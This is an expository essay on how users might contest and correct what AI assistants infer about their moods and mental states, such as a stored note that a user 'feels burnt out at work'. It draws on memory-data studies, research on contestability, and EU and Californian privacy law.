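# Letting users contest and correct what an AI system infers about their inner states

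## What is inferred about a person's mind, and how can it be contested?

Many AI systems infer what their users feel, want, believe or intend. Chat assistants use conversations to do this, social platforms use likes and clicks, and smartwatches use the pulse. Users rarely see these inferences, but some assistants now show people part of what they have stored about them and let them change it. To *contest* an inference is to dispute it and have the dispute considered. This is harder for a mood or a motive than for a wrong address, which someone can look up. The person who objects may know their own mind best, but they may also be mistaken or have something to hide.

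Suppose a woman has used a chat assistant for months to draft emails, plan her weeks and occasionally grumble about her job. The assistant's notes on her include the line "feels burnt out at work". She finds it and replies that she was only tired that week.

She may well be right, in which case accepting her reply removes a mistake that would have affected later answers. But Ayres, Quaye and colleagues (2026) remark in *Identifying Burnout in Pediatric Clinicians Using Wearable Biometric Data* that clinicians often fail to recognise their own burnout until the damage is plain. If that is true of her, accepting her reply discards an accurate note. Her words are the same in both cases. The central difficulty is that the system often cannot tell whether a correction fixes a wrong inference or spoils a right one.

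The note may also have been true in March and out of date by June, or she and the assistant may mean different things by "burnt out". The questionnaire that Ayres and colleagues used divides burnout into emotional exhaustion, depersonalization (growing callous towards the people one works with) and a reduced sense of accomplishment. By that definition, a tired week is at most mild exhaustion, but someone could say they are burnt out, or deny it, without having the definition in mind.

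### From raw data to a conclusion about a mind

An *inner state* is a feeling, mood, desire, belief, intention, motive or lasting trait that others cannot observe directly. An *inference* is a conclusion about a person that goes beyond what the person stated. If a user types "I am burnt out" and the assistant stores that, it has recorded a self-report without inferring anything.

In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built software that shows people inferences from their own ChatGPT histories, to study their reactions. The software first extracts observations from a user's messages, then derives inferences from those observations. In an example close to the burnout case, a user wants help with a sick-leave note to her manager and mentions that she woke up with a fever again and can still send a client handoff that night. The software extracts these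 facts as observations and derives "May Feel Work Pressure While Sick" from them, with a confidence of 78%. She never mentioned pressure; the language model supplied it from general knowledge of workplaces.

They reserve the word "memory" for facts extracted from what the user said. Commercial assistants do not separate such facts from inferences so neatly, so it is more useful to define *memory* loosely, as the set of facts and summaries about a user that an assistant stores and reuses in later conversations, whether or not some of them are inferences. The broader term *user model* covers everything a system holds about one user, including whatever the model encodes in its internal activity and never writes down. The line about burnout is in the memory, where the woman can read it. Other parts of the user model may also indicate burnout without ever appearing on her screen.

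AI systems can infer a person's state from behaviour as well as text. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that takes in screenshots, file activity and notifications, and writes "propositions" about the user in plain English, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. While one of the researchers was writing the paper, the system assigned 0.8 to the proposition that he was working on a particular section, but only 0.5 to the proposition that he was struggling with the technical evaluation. Each proposition also has links to its evidence and a decay factor, which estimates how quickly it will go out of date. The decay factor is relevant to the burnout example because the same messages can support both "tired" and "burnt out", which differ mainly in how long they should be expected to last.

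Eighteen people judged the propositions that this system had drawn from their email. They rated 76% accurate on average, and all of those with the highest confidence. That is a good result, but it treats the users' judgments as the *ground truth*, the standard for whether an inference is right. This hardly matters for a proposition such as "is invited to a friend's wedding", but it matters a good deal for "is struggling", because if a user denied a real struggle, the system's correct inference would be counted as an error.

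Systems can also infer mental states from face, voice and posture, but these cues are ambiguous. Gena (2026), in *Mind Modeling*, points out that a single hesitation can mean uncertainty, anxiety or avoidance. In her example, a robot helps an elderly person with daily medication, and the person hesitates and does not mention the pills. They may believe they have already taken them, may have forgotten, or may not want to discuss it. Gena wants the robot to keep all three hypotheses open, each with its own confidence, and to ask the person. Her paper is a conceptual proposal and reports no experiment, but it shows how much interpretation is needed to infer a belief from a pause.

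The evidence that bodily sensors can avoid these problems is discouraging, at least for stress. In *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data*, a study by Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues, 781 students wore a Garmin watch for three months and answered short surveys four times a day. The watch data matched the students' answers well for sleep and less well for tiredness. For most of the students, the watch's stress readings had little or no relationship to the stress they reported. Siepe and colleagues suggest that the watch may measure bodily arousal while the surveys measure felt strain, though both are called stress. Eiko Fried, a member of the team, told Leiden University (2025) that "there's no such thing as objective data", given missing readings and measurement error.

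Ayres and colleagues seem to have done better with burnout itself. They trained a model on three months of smartwatch data from 41 clinicians, and it reached an AUC of 0.88. (AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen burnt-out clinician above a randomly chosen one who is not; 0.5 is guessing.) The result is shaky because the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.70 to 1.00, there was no separate test group, and the team had already picked 122 promising measurements out of 756 by looking at all 41 people, which tends to inflate the score. They also set the threshold for "higher risk" at the group's own median scores, because no accepted clinical cutoff exists. The labels came from the clinicians' questionnaire answers, so even a model that uses pulse data learned what counts as burnout from what people said about themselves.

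### What a user may be allowed to do

A user who dislikes a note about herself might want any of several things, and products tend to run them together. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a help page as it stood in October 2026, gives a fair picture of what a large commercial assistant offers. Applied to the burnout note, there are five possible controls:

- She can see it. ChatGPT shows a summary of what it remembers and, under some answers, the sources it drew on. Neither is complete: OpenAI warns that the summary may omit details and that the sources may not show every factor behind a response.
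- She can delete it. This takes more work than it sounds. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory made from it, and to remove the information fully she has to delete the saved memory, the original chat and any other place where it appears.
- She can edit it, say to "was tired in the second week of March". ChatGPT lets users type a correction or highlight a passage and correct that. (What chatbots then do with corrections is a separate matter.)
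- She can dispute it and get an answer. Someone or something would have to consider her objection and then change the note, keep it, or mark it as disputed, and give reasons. OpenAI's page describes no procedure of this kind.
- She can restrict its use without claiming that it is false. An option called "Don't mention this again" reduces future references to a piece of information and leaves the original source in place.

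Some participants in the study by Monteiro and colleagues wanted wrong inferences corrected, while others accepted an accurate inference as long as they could restrict who else used it. Such restrictions can be incomplete. Turning off ChatGPT's memory does not switch off certain safety uses of context in rare, high-risk situations, so a note about someone's mental state is more likely than most information to be used despite the user's settings.

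A user might delete an inference because it is false, because it is true but private, or because it is no longer true. A developer who trains a model to treat every deletion as evidence of error will teach it that correct inferences about private matters are wrong.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 Chinese users, most of them students, for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*. The interviewees wanted to see what an assistant had inferred and how confident it was, and to be able to delete inferences. One imagined a warning icon that would appear when new information conflicted with old and let the user choose whether to accept the update. Zhang and colleagues propose that assistants treat their inferences as hypotheses for the user to validate. This would be much better than storing inferences without telling the user, but it assumes that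 the user's answer settles whether an inference is correct. That assumption is much safer for an inference about someone's home town than for one about burnout.

Contesting an inference also differs from contesting a decision that rests on it. Say the assistant, going by its note, leaves an ambitious project out of the weekly plan it drafts. The woman can object to the plan or to the note. Gena's notation helps to show where each objection lands. Let $m_t$ be the system's current hypotheses about the user's mind, $E_t$ the evidence it has extracted from raw observations, $s_t$ the system's own internal state and $c_t$ the constraints of the situation. Then

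$$m_{t+1} = U(m_t, E_t, s_t) \qquad a_t = \pi(m_t, s_t, c_t)$$

where $U$ is the rule for updating hypotheses and $\pi$ the rule for choosing an action $a_t$. An objection to the plan is aimed at $a_t$, or at the rule $\pi$ that produced it. An objection to the note is aimed at $m_t$.

Either objection can be valid when the other is not. She may be burnt out and still be entitled to have the project in her plan, since it is her week. Or the note may be wrong and the plan sensible anyway because her calendar is full. If the assistant fixes only the plan, the note stays in $m_t$ and will shape next week's plan, the tone of the assistant's emails, and anything else that uses it. Fixing only the note doesn't change the plan she already followed last week.

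The equations do not specify how her reply should change $m_t$. It could overwrite $m_t$ directly, as an edit button does, or it could enter $E_t$ as one more piece of evidence, which $U$ would weigh against months of chats. Gena's loop treats the user's answer as a new observation, and Gena calls for ways to contest what the system assumes, but she does not say how much such an answer should count.

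### 2,050 notes from ChatGPT

Notes like the one in the example are common. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected them from regular ChatGPT users recruited through Prolific, a platform for finding study participants. Participants used their right under the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, to get a copy of their data, and donated it. Of the 80 participants, 65 had memory entries, 2,050 in total. The researchers could use the logs to trace each entry back to the message that had triggered it.

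Dash and colleagues report that ChatGPT created 96% of the entries without an explicit request. They searched the triggering messages for phrases such as "remember", "note that", "store" and "forget", and found one for only 84 entries. A keyword search will miss requests phrased in other words, and the phrases the paper gives as examples are all English, while 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages. The true share of requested entries is probably somewhat above 4%, but it would have to be many times higher to change the conclusion that ChatGPT creates most entries without being asked.

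To identify psychological content, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o, a language model, read every entry and mark whether it mentioned any of seven kinds of mental state: emotions, desires, intentions, perceptions, knowledge, beliefs, and the understanding of non-literal language. They instructed it to mark only states that the wording stated or implied, then to check its own labels in a second pass. It found at least one kind in 52% of entries. Two of the researchers labelled a smaller sample by hand, agreeing with each other 96% of the time and with the model 93% of the time. These percentages make the labelling look slightly more reliable than it was, because two readers count as agreeing whenever both leave a rare category blank.

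The term "psychological" is broad here. Desires, a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals, appear in 73% of the psychological entries. Emotions appear in only 14%, or roughly 150 of the 2,050 entries in the collection. Some of these are still intimate. One records that the user has felt lonely at times despite having friends and family, and another describes a fear of failure over major career decisions.

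Dash and colleagues describe 84% of memories as directly grounded in what the user said, but this is the figure most open to misreading. It measures how many of the words in an entry also occur in the user's history, which includes earlier memories. The overlap falls to 47% when the comparison uses only the message that triggered the entry. The researchers note that old memories may be shaping new ones. If so, "burnt out" written in March can count as support for "burnt out" written in June. Shared words are also weak evidence of shared meaning. If the woman had written that her colleague feels burnt out at work, the note about her would still overlap perfectly with her message.

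A second measure comes closer to what one would want to know. GPT-4o rated how well each entry followed from the user's history:

| Rating | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Directly stated or paraphrased | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% |

When a participant asked for cheap meals that would give more energy, ChatGPT wrote an entry saying that he wanted to improve his energy through his diet, which the rating model classed as logically inferred. Someone who asked for "bands like Nirvana" got the entry "User likes Nirvana", which was rated weakly supported. Some of the low ratings are too low because the user had uploaded a file that the rating model didn't have. Other ratings may be too high, because the rating model comes from the same company as ChatGPT and may accept weak inferences that it would have made itself. Two of the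 researchers checked 50 ratings by hand and agreed with about 94% of them, which makes this bias less of a concern but doesn't rule it out.

None of these measures tests whether an entry is true of the person. Dash and colleagues checked whether ChatGPT's notes were faithful to the conversations and found that they mostly were. The researchers did not ask participants whether the notes were true, so the 84% does not measure how often ChatGPT's inferences about their minds were correct.

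ChatGPT's memory system has also changed since then. The donated entries are "saved memories", which the assistant wrote one at a time during conversations. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company began rolling out a background system in June 2026 that combines many past chats into a picture of the user and keeps revising it. This should help with stale notes, which OpenAI names as a weakness of the old design, but it also makes a note harder to contest. The woman could have pointed to the message that triggered a saved memory and explained what that week was like. A conclusion drawn from months of chats may have no single message behind it, and it may not appear in the summary she sees.

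## What do research and law on contesting automated decisions offer here?

For about a decade, researchers have studied how people can contest automated decisions, mostly about loans, job applications, benefits and fines. Much of their work also applies to a note an AI system makes about a user, such as "feels burnt out at work". The user has to know that the note exists, and she needs some account of where it came from and somewhere to send an objection. Ruling on that objection is harder. A bank can check a disputed income against a payslip, but no comparable document shows a person's mood.

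### Contestability as a design aim

One of the first proposals to design for contestability came from a case fairly close to inner states. *Designing contestability* (Hirsch, Merced and colleagues, 2017) describes a tool for assessing and training psychotherapists, and proposes contestability as a principle for systems that evaluate human behaviour. A follow-up, *It's hard to argue with a computer* (Hirsch, Soma and Merced, 2018), describes such a tool, called CORE-MI. It takes a recorded session of motivational interviewing, a counselling style that draws out the client's own reasons for change, and labels what the counsellor says. It then uses the labels to compute scores, counting open questions and reflections in the counsellor's favour and unsolicited advice and confrontation against.

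The 2017 team worried that an employer might use such scores as a crude measure of staff. They wanted the therapist to be able to correct errors and record disagreement. They also asked the system's makers to test it to raise its accuracy, make its outputs legible (with explanations, confidence scores and a way to trace each output), train its users, and keep monitoring it for systematic faults.

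The therapist in this case has two advantages over someone who disputes a note about their own mood. She is an expert in what the system measures, and there is a recording. If the system marks a sentence as unsolicited advice, a supervisor can listen to it. CORE-MI assesses what the therapist did in the session, not what she felt or intended.

In *Human intervention in automated decision-making* (2019), Almada argued that the means to contest a decision should be a requirement at every stage of a system's life. He considered the legal right to human intervention weak because it is unclear which decisions it covers and people often lack the information to use it. The person who intervenes may also be biased. At a minimum, he wanted users and third parties to be able to "effectively seek human intervention", as quoted in *Designing for Contestation* (2021). He also wanted a representative sample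 of the people affected to take part in the design. For a chat assistant, that would mean asking users before launch whether it should write notes about their moods at all, a question they can't raise by correcting individual notes.

Sarra (2020) argued in *Put Dialectics into the Machine* that to contest a decision, a person must engage with its substance and get a substantive answer. Getting a human involved or objecting generally to the outcome is not enough. By this standard, the edit button in ChatGPT's memory is not a way to contest an inference, though in one way it gives the user more, because she gets the correction without having to argue for it. Most of this literature assumes that an institution holds the power to decide and a person must persuade it. That describes someone whose employer or insurer holds such a note about her much better than it describes someone editing her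 own assistant's notes.

Institutions have a fairly conventional process in mind. Australia's government published a draft ethics framework for AI in 2019 with contestability as one of its eight principles. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed the 65 public submissions that mentioned contesting, appeals or redress. The submitters disagreed about whether contestability matters in itself or only as a means to fairness and accountability, but they largely described the same steps: the person learns of the decision and of the right to contest it, receives an explanation, finds a clear route to a review, and gets a new decision. Someone also has to decide beforehand what people can contest, who may do so (perhaps a group, or a lawyer on someone's behalf), who is accountable, and whether the reviewer is independent.

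Most submitters who named a process named one that already exists for human decisions, such as an internal complaint, an ombudsman or a court. That could work for a refused loan, but it would not work for assistant memories in general, because the ChatGPT users who donated theirs to Dash and colleagues had about 32 each. The submissions came mainly from academics and companies, so they provide little evidence of what people subject to automated decisions want.

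Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Contestable AI by Design*, gathered the recommendations of papers from 2016 to 2021 into one framework, with five features that a system should have and six practices for the people who build and run it. Here are the features, with what each might amount to for the burnout note:

| Feature | What it requires | For "feels burnt out at work" |
|---|---|---|
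| Built-in safeguards | Limits on what the system can do alone, for example a second system that checks its decisions and passes disagreements to a person | A second model flags notes that it would not have drawn from the same chats |
| Interactive control | A way to override a decision or add context | She edits the note, or explains what March was like |
| Explanations | How the system reached the decision, and why the decision is a good one | The messages behind the note, and a reason for keeping notes on moods |
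| Human review | A reviewer who can change the decision and has more to go on than the system's output | The reviewer reads the same chats and hears her side |
| Tools for scrutiny | Documentation and performance figures for outsiders | Error rates for notes about moods, which need a ground truth |

The first three features mostly carry over to inferences about inner states. The last two are harder to apply because users have no record of their inner states that could settle a dispute the way a payslip can settle one about income. The framework relies on human review to catch machine errors because a person can draw on context and tacit knowledge, but a stranger reading someone's chats has little of either.

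The six practices are safeguards set before development starts, debate with affected people over how to model them, quality checks before release, quality checks after release, training for users, and oversight by third parties. As part of the checks after release, Alfrink and colleagues note that developers can feed successful challenges back into training, even as a reward signal. That would be risky here because nobody has checked the correction when a user strikes out "burnt out", whereas someone has checked an income figure corrected through an appeal against a lender. The framework is also a synthesis of other people's proposals, and Alfrink and colleagues offer it as a starting point for testing.

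### What people want from an appeal

Most of these proposals came from theory. For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed people who might be subject to an automated decision, 21 people who had rented out their homes to visitors. They showed each participant a fictional letter from the participant's own city, which said that the city had found an illegal holiday rental at their address, that an AI system had helped to find it, and that a further offence could cost them up to €21,750. The researchers modelled the system on one that Amsterdam had designed but, as of January 2024, had not deployed. They then showed the participants an information sheet that included the factors behind the risk score, such as "street code +3.87" and "anonymous reporter +2.5".

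All the participants first wanted to know why the system had flagged them, and the list of factors did not explain this. One asked whether the city meant that they had rented illegally, or only that there was some probability that they had. The same question applies to any assistant that infers someone's state of mind with 78% confidence. Participants generally preferred a human reviewer, and many wanted an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge. They generally agreed that correcting the AI's mistakes is not the citizen's job, and a few wanted compensation for their time.

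The most useful finding for inner states is that some participants began to question the system itself, but only in the case of an owner who had never rented the place out. That owner had to prove that something had not happened, which was much harder than producing a licence. A person told that she is anxious is in much the same position. She has no document to disprove it, so her best argument may be that the system's confidence is unjustified.

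Some participants also thought that people who had received similar letters could challenge the system together, and that comparing cases might expose patterns in its errors. This could also help people contest inferences about their inner states. A night-shift nurse cannot prove on her own that she writes at 3 a.m. for reasons other than anxiety, but several hundred night-shift nurses with the same note could make a strong case that the system is mistaking their working hours for a sign of anxiety.

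The interviews should be read with caution because all the participants had at least a bachelor's degree, the letter was hypothetical, and a few admitted they would not have read the information sheet outside an interview. Less well-off people face other obstacles. For Harvard CRCS's *Contestability on the Margins*, researchers asked people in the United States and India about applying for public services and appealing refusals. An explanation was necessary but not enough, because some people were afraid to contest a decision and others had no access to legal knowledge. *Designing for Contestation* cites an earlier survey by Myers West that found 245 social media users who had chosen not to appeal when a platform took action against them. Some did not know how, and some expected no reply. Silence is therefore weak evidence that a user agrees with an inference, and a developer who counts uncontested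 notes as confirmed will overestimate the system's accuracy.

In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) tested whether people want an appeal only because it fixes mistakes. They asked 1,919 US job seekers to make eight choices each between two imaginary hiring systems. They randomly varied who made the decision, how many qualified applicants the system wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%), and whether it offered an explanation, a human alternative from the start, a human re-review after rejection, and an independent bias audit. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate how much each feature affects people's choices.

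| Change to the system | Rise in the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| AI screens and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Human re-review after rejection | 15.6 |
| Human option from the start | 12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

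People valued the re-review about equally whether the system made few errors or many. Its value changed by no more than 3 percentage points across the range of error rates, and Wang and colleagues had decided in advance to treat a change of less than 5 points as negligible. If people valued the re-review only as a way to fix errors, they should have valued it more in systems that made more of them. Wang and colleagues conclude that applicants may value procedure partly for its own sake, so making a system more accurate does not replace a right to appeal.

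The finding reliably describes what people chose, but why they chose it is less certain. Participants saw that a re-review was available but not how well it worked. Even the best system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants, so an appeal still had many errors to fix. And people comparing twelve cells of a table in a paid online task may add up the attractive features without working out that an appeal is worth more when errors are common. Still, the result is a reason for developers to hesitate before arguing that accurate inferences about moods need no means of objection. And if people like having an appeal whether or not it catches errors, their satisfaction with it is not evidence that it catches them.

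In *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) theorise that people prefer human review because they want control over the process to improve their chances of a favourable outcome, and expect a human reviewer to be easier to influence than an algorithm. In their online study, people with a greater desire for control over their lives preferred human review more strongly. If reviewers are open to influence, appeals may go to whoever is most persuasive when the only evidence is what the person says. The harm is limited when a document can decide the matter.

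### What evidence would justify a reversal

A procedure for appeals still needs a standard for who wins them. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, supply one for yes-or-no decisions. They start by separating the decision that a person actually receives from two senses in which a decision can be correct. Let $y$ be the fact that the decision-maker cares about but cannot observe, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan. Let $x$ be the applicant's true features, $p(x)$ the real probability that $y = 1$ for people with those features, and $\tau$ the threshold that the decision-maker has chosen. The decision-maker has only recorded features $\tilde{x}$, which may contain mistakes, and a model $\hat{p}$, which only estimates $p$. Then

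$$d^* = y, \qquad d = \mathbf{1}[\,p(x) > \tau\,], \qquad \hat{d} = \mathbf{1}[\,\hat{p}(\tilde{x}) > \tau\,]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The first decision fits the facts, the second is the best that anyone could do with those features, and the third is the one that the person actually receives. Someone can contest $\hat{d}$ because it differs from $d^*$ (it is wrong about her) or because it differs from $d$ (it is wrong about what her features warrant). In both cases she holds the decision-maker to its own standards, so there is no need to agree on ethics first.

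Freiesleben and colleagues then show that the usual explanations of a model's output support neither complaint very well. Suppose an explanation shows that asking for a larger loan would have raised a rejected applicant's chances. Even if she is right that this is absurd, they prove, it follows only that the model is wrong about some case similar to hers. That is true of most models, and her own refusal may still be correct. The same goes for counterfactual explanations, which describe a similar applicant who would have got the loan.

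They identify three kinds of evidence that do better. One is *predictive multiplicity*, meaning that equally good models disagree about the person. Developers make many arbitrary choices when they train a model, such as the random seed, and different choices would have produced different models with about the same accuracy. Suppose a developer trains 20 such models on the same data, and 13 classify the woman as burnt out while 7 do not. If her features warrant "burnt out", 7 models are wrong about her, and if they don't, 13 are. So a model picked at random from the set has at least a 35% chance of being wrong about what her features warrant. In general, this lower bound is the smaller of the two shares.

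Another kind is an *incorrect feature value*, where the system relied on false information about the person and would have decided differently with the true value. To find such errors, people need access to the data held about them and a way to query the model with different values. This is the wrong-income case, and it comes closest to an ordinary correction.

The remaining kind is *neglected overruling evidence*, true and relevant information that the system never considered. For example, a student flagged by cheating-detection software can produce her drafts. Freiesleben and colleagues justify considering such evidence with a theorem. If the decision-maker knows the true probabilities both with and without the extra evidence, using it cannot increase the expected number of wrong decisions. (This holds for a plain count of errors when the decision threshold is one half; at other thresholds,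 it holds for errors weighted by how serious they are.) In practice the decision-maker rarely knows how much a new kind of evidence should change the probability, so the two sides have to negotiate how much it counts. Freiesleben and colleagues also assume that both sides want the correct outcome, and leave open what happens when the two sides' interests conflict.

Multiplicity matters less if a human makes the final decision with other information at hand. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in selective college admissions, found little evidence that reviewers' decisions depended on which of two equally defensible scores they saw. The reviewers also had essays, recommendation letters and their own discretion, and may have given the score little weight. When an assistant drafts a weekly plan from its own note, no human reviewer weighs the note against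 other information first.

### The rights on the books

Several provisions of European law already give people some rights to contest automated decisions. The GDPR generally forbids decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Where a contract or the person's consent makes such a decision lawful, Article 22(3) guarantees at least human intervention, a chance for the person to state their view, and the right to contest the decision, but it does not specify how contesting should work. Having an employee click "approve" is not enough to count as human intervention. In *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, the AEPD, Spain's data protection authority, recommends assessing the authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence of the person who intervenes.

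A note that only affects how an assistant plans someone's week almost certainly falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR, because its effects are too small. But an inference can itself count as a decision. In the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023 (C-634/21), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. By the same reasoning, a company that sells burnout scores to employers could be making decisions about the employees if the employers draw strongly on those scores when they set shifts.

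In February 2025, the Court ruled on explanations in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that giving her a formula was not enough. It suggested that showing her how different data would have led to a different result might be enough. Freiesleben and colleagues consider this kind of explanation, known as a counterfactual explanation, too weak to overturn a decision. They argue that the GDPR should also entitle people to query the model and to learn how far equally good models disagree, but this is their interpretation, and the ruling required neither.

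Article 16 is more relevant to a user who objects to the note itself. It gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data about them corrected and incomplete data completed, including by adding a statement of their own. It was long unclear whether this right covered opinions and assessments. In *YS and Others* (2014), decided under the GDPR's predecessor, applicants for Dutch residence permits wanted to see the internal legal analysis of their cases. The Court held that the facts about them in the file were personal data but the analysis was not, partly because an applicant could not check its accuracy and have it corrected.

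The Court took a broader view in *Nowak* (2017), where a trainee accountant in Ireland wanted to see the script of an exam he had failed. It said personal data includes opinions and assessments that relate to the person, so both his answers and the examiner's comments qualified. A note about a user's mood would seem to qualify as well. However, the Court said accuracy depends on the purpose of the data. A candidate cannot use the right to rectification to improve his answers after the exam, because the script is meant to record his mistakes. But he can have an examiner's comment rectified if it doesn't record what the examiner thought.

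That last rule probably does not carry over to an AI system's notes about a user. If it did, a note that faithfully recorded the model's conclusion would count as accurate even if the conclusion was false. An examiner's comment is a judgment of a script that everyone can read, but "Feels burnt out at work" is a factual claim about the user. The assistant will act on it as fact, so she can reasonably say that it is inaccurate if she is not burnt out.

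The remaining question is proof, and one ruling on it concerns something close to an inner state. In *Deldits* (C-247/23), decided in March 2025, a transgender man with refugee status in Hungary had asked the asylum authority to correct the gender in its register, and had submitted medical certificates. The Court held that the authority could require relevant and sufficient evidence, within reason, but not proof of surgery. So Article 16 can apply to something that depends largely on what a person says about himself, and the holder of the data may still ask for more than his word. Because the ruling concerned an official register and a lasting identity, it gives little guidance on what evidence anyone could reasonably demand about a temporary state, such as a week of tiredness.

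The EU's AI Act deals with inferred emotions more directly, but mostly by restricting the systems rather than letting people correct the inferences. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. It classes emotion recognition in other settings as high-risk. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. Deployers must also tell people that an emotion recognition system is being used on them. The Act leaves a large gap because it defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, and the Commission reads the ban the same way. A system that infers burnout from the wording of someone's messages is outside the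 definition.

California's consumer privacy act comes closer to covering inferred inner states explicitly. It counts inferences as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile of someone's preferences, psychological trends, attitudes and similar traits. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that a business must disclose such inferences to the person on request, including those it generated internally. Californians can also ask a business to correct inaccurate information. Under the regulations, the business must weigh all the circumstances, including whether the information is objective or subjective and what documents each side has. A person's word alone may be enough if the business did not produce the information and has no documentation for it. That provision would not help the woman in the example, because the company whose assistant inferred her burnout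 produced the information itself and has months of chats as documentation.

### An appeal without documents

OpenAI's age prediction shows how well an appeal can work when a document can prove the disputed fact. When OpenAI introduced the system to ChatGPT in January 2026, it said the model estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the account's age, the times of day the user is active, how they use the service, and their stated age. Users classified as minors get a more restricted version. An adult misclassified as a minor can verify her age with a selfie or an identity document through Persona, an identity-checking company.

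Inferring someone's age from her hours and habits is as indirect as inferring her mood or burnout from her emails. But she can appeal without explaining why she chats after school hours or arguing about what the model learned from teenagers, because an identity card proves her age whatever the model inferred. The appeal is also designed for people with a reason to lie. A stated age is only one signal among several, since a 15-year-old can type "I am 34". The drawback is that she has to give another company a picture of her face or her ID to correct a guess.

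If the system infers "you are anxious" and she denies it, she could fill in an anxiety questionnaire, but that only restates her own account in a more orderly form. A clinician's letter would carry more weight, although the clinician will have relied heavily on what she said. Her colleagues could report how she seems to them. Unlike the identity card, none of these would settle the dispute regardless of what she says and what the model inferred.

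Of the three kinds of evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues describe, an incorrect feature value applies best to inferred moods. No document records the mood itself, but there is often a record of what the system inferred it from. If the note rests on a message in which the woman was describing her colleague, or on pulse data from a week when her husband wore the watch, anyone can check that, so her objection doesn't depend on her insight into herself. This only works if the system keeps the link between an inference and its evidence. The system built by Shaikh and colleagues does, but a background summary of many chats may not. Even if her objection succeeds, it removes the support for "anxious" without showing that she is calm.

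Predictive multiplicity also still applies here, and using it requires no effort from the user. If equally good models disagree about whether she is anxious, the system has no basis for a firm statement, and it could tell her so or drop the note. But agreement between models doesn't show that they are right, because twenty models trained on the same questionnaire answers can all learn the same mistaken link between text and anxiety.

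When a user disputes an inference that they are anxious, their denial is usually the new evidence, whereas a student accused of cheating can produce drafts that exist independently of the denial. The user's denial is relevant, but how far it should change the conclusion depends on how well people know their own moods and how candidly they report them. Work on lending and hiring doesn't help with that question, because cases in those fields seldom depend on it. The standard for overruling an inference is also harder to improve for anxiety. A lender eventually finds out which borrowers repaid and can use that to learn which kinds of appeal deserved to succeed, but a system that infers anxiety may never find out whether the user was anxious.

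Two other tools still work because they don't depend on whether the inference is true. First, the woman can contest how someone uses the inference. A reviewer who cannot tell whether she is anxious can still judge that anxiety is no reason to keep her off a project, or that her employer should not have had the note. The EU's ban on emotion recognition at work applies the same idea to a whole class of cases, protecting employees whether or not the system reads them correctly. Second, she can have the note deleted or its use restricted. California's regulations let a business delete contested information instead of correcting it, if deletion does not harm the person.

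A developer can also have the assistant record what a user wrote instead of what it inferred about her feelings. No document can settle whether she "feels burnt out at work", but if the record says she "wrote on 12 March that she was exhausted and dreaded Monday", she can open the chat and show any error. The assistant can still draw a conclusion from the message when it needs one, and draw a new one in June that takes into account whatever she has said since. This leaves less to dispute, but the assistant still eventually has to decide whether to treat her as burnt out.

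## Who judges a person's inner states better, the person or the system?

When no document can settle whether a woman feels burnt out, the dispute is between her word and the system's inference. Most people would believe her, because they presume that someone who sincerely says what she feels, thinks or wants is right. They don't presume this when she describes someone else's mind. Philosophers call this standing *first-person authority*. Hardly any of them now think it makes people infallible, and they disagree about where it comes from. The disagreement matters in practice because each explanation supports a user's word about some inner states but gives little support to her word about others.

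### Three explanations of first-person authority

One explanation is that people have better access to their own minds. The woman feels the dread on Sunday evening, while the assistant reads only what she types. This access seems best for sensations. *Self-Knowledge* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003, revised November 2026) reports that many philosophers think how a pain seems and how it is are the same thing, which leaves little room for error.

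A weaker form of the idea applies to attitudes such as desires. Peter Carruthers argues that people work out their own attitudes with the same mental faculty that they use to read other people. But they can also use their inner speech and mental images, which nobody else has access to. In Krista Lawlor's example, a woman standing by her son's crib finds the words "have another" going through her head. She can't tell at once whether this is a longing or an idle thought, so she tests it in a way no outsider could, by imagining that she is holding a newborn. She notices that this makes her happy and concludes that she wants another child, though she could be wrong.

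But a person who has the evidence may still misread it. William James objected that to know a mental state, a person must also classify it. Someone can be fully aware of a feeling of heaviness and misclassify it as tiredness. The risk is greater with "burnt out", at least in the questionnaire sense that Ayres and colleagues used, because no momentary feeling could determine whether the term applies.

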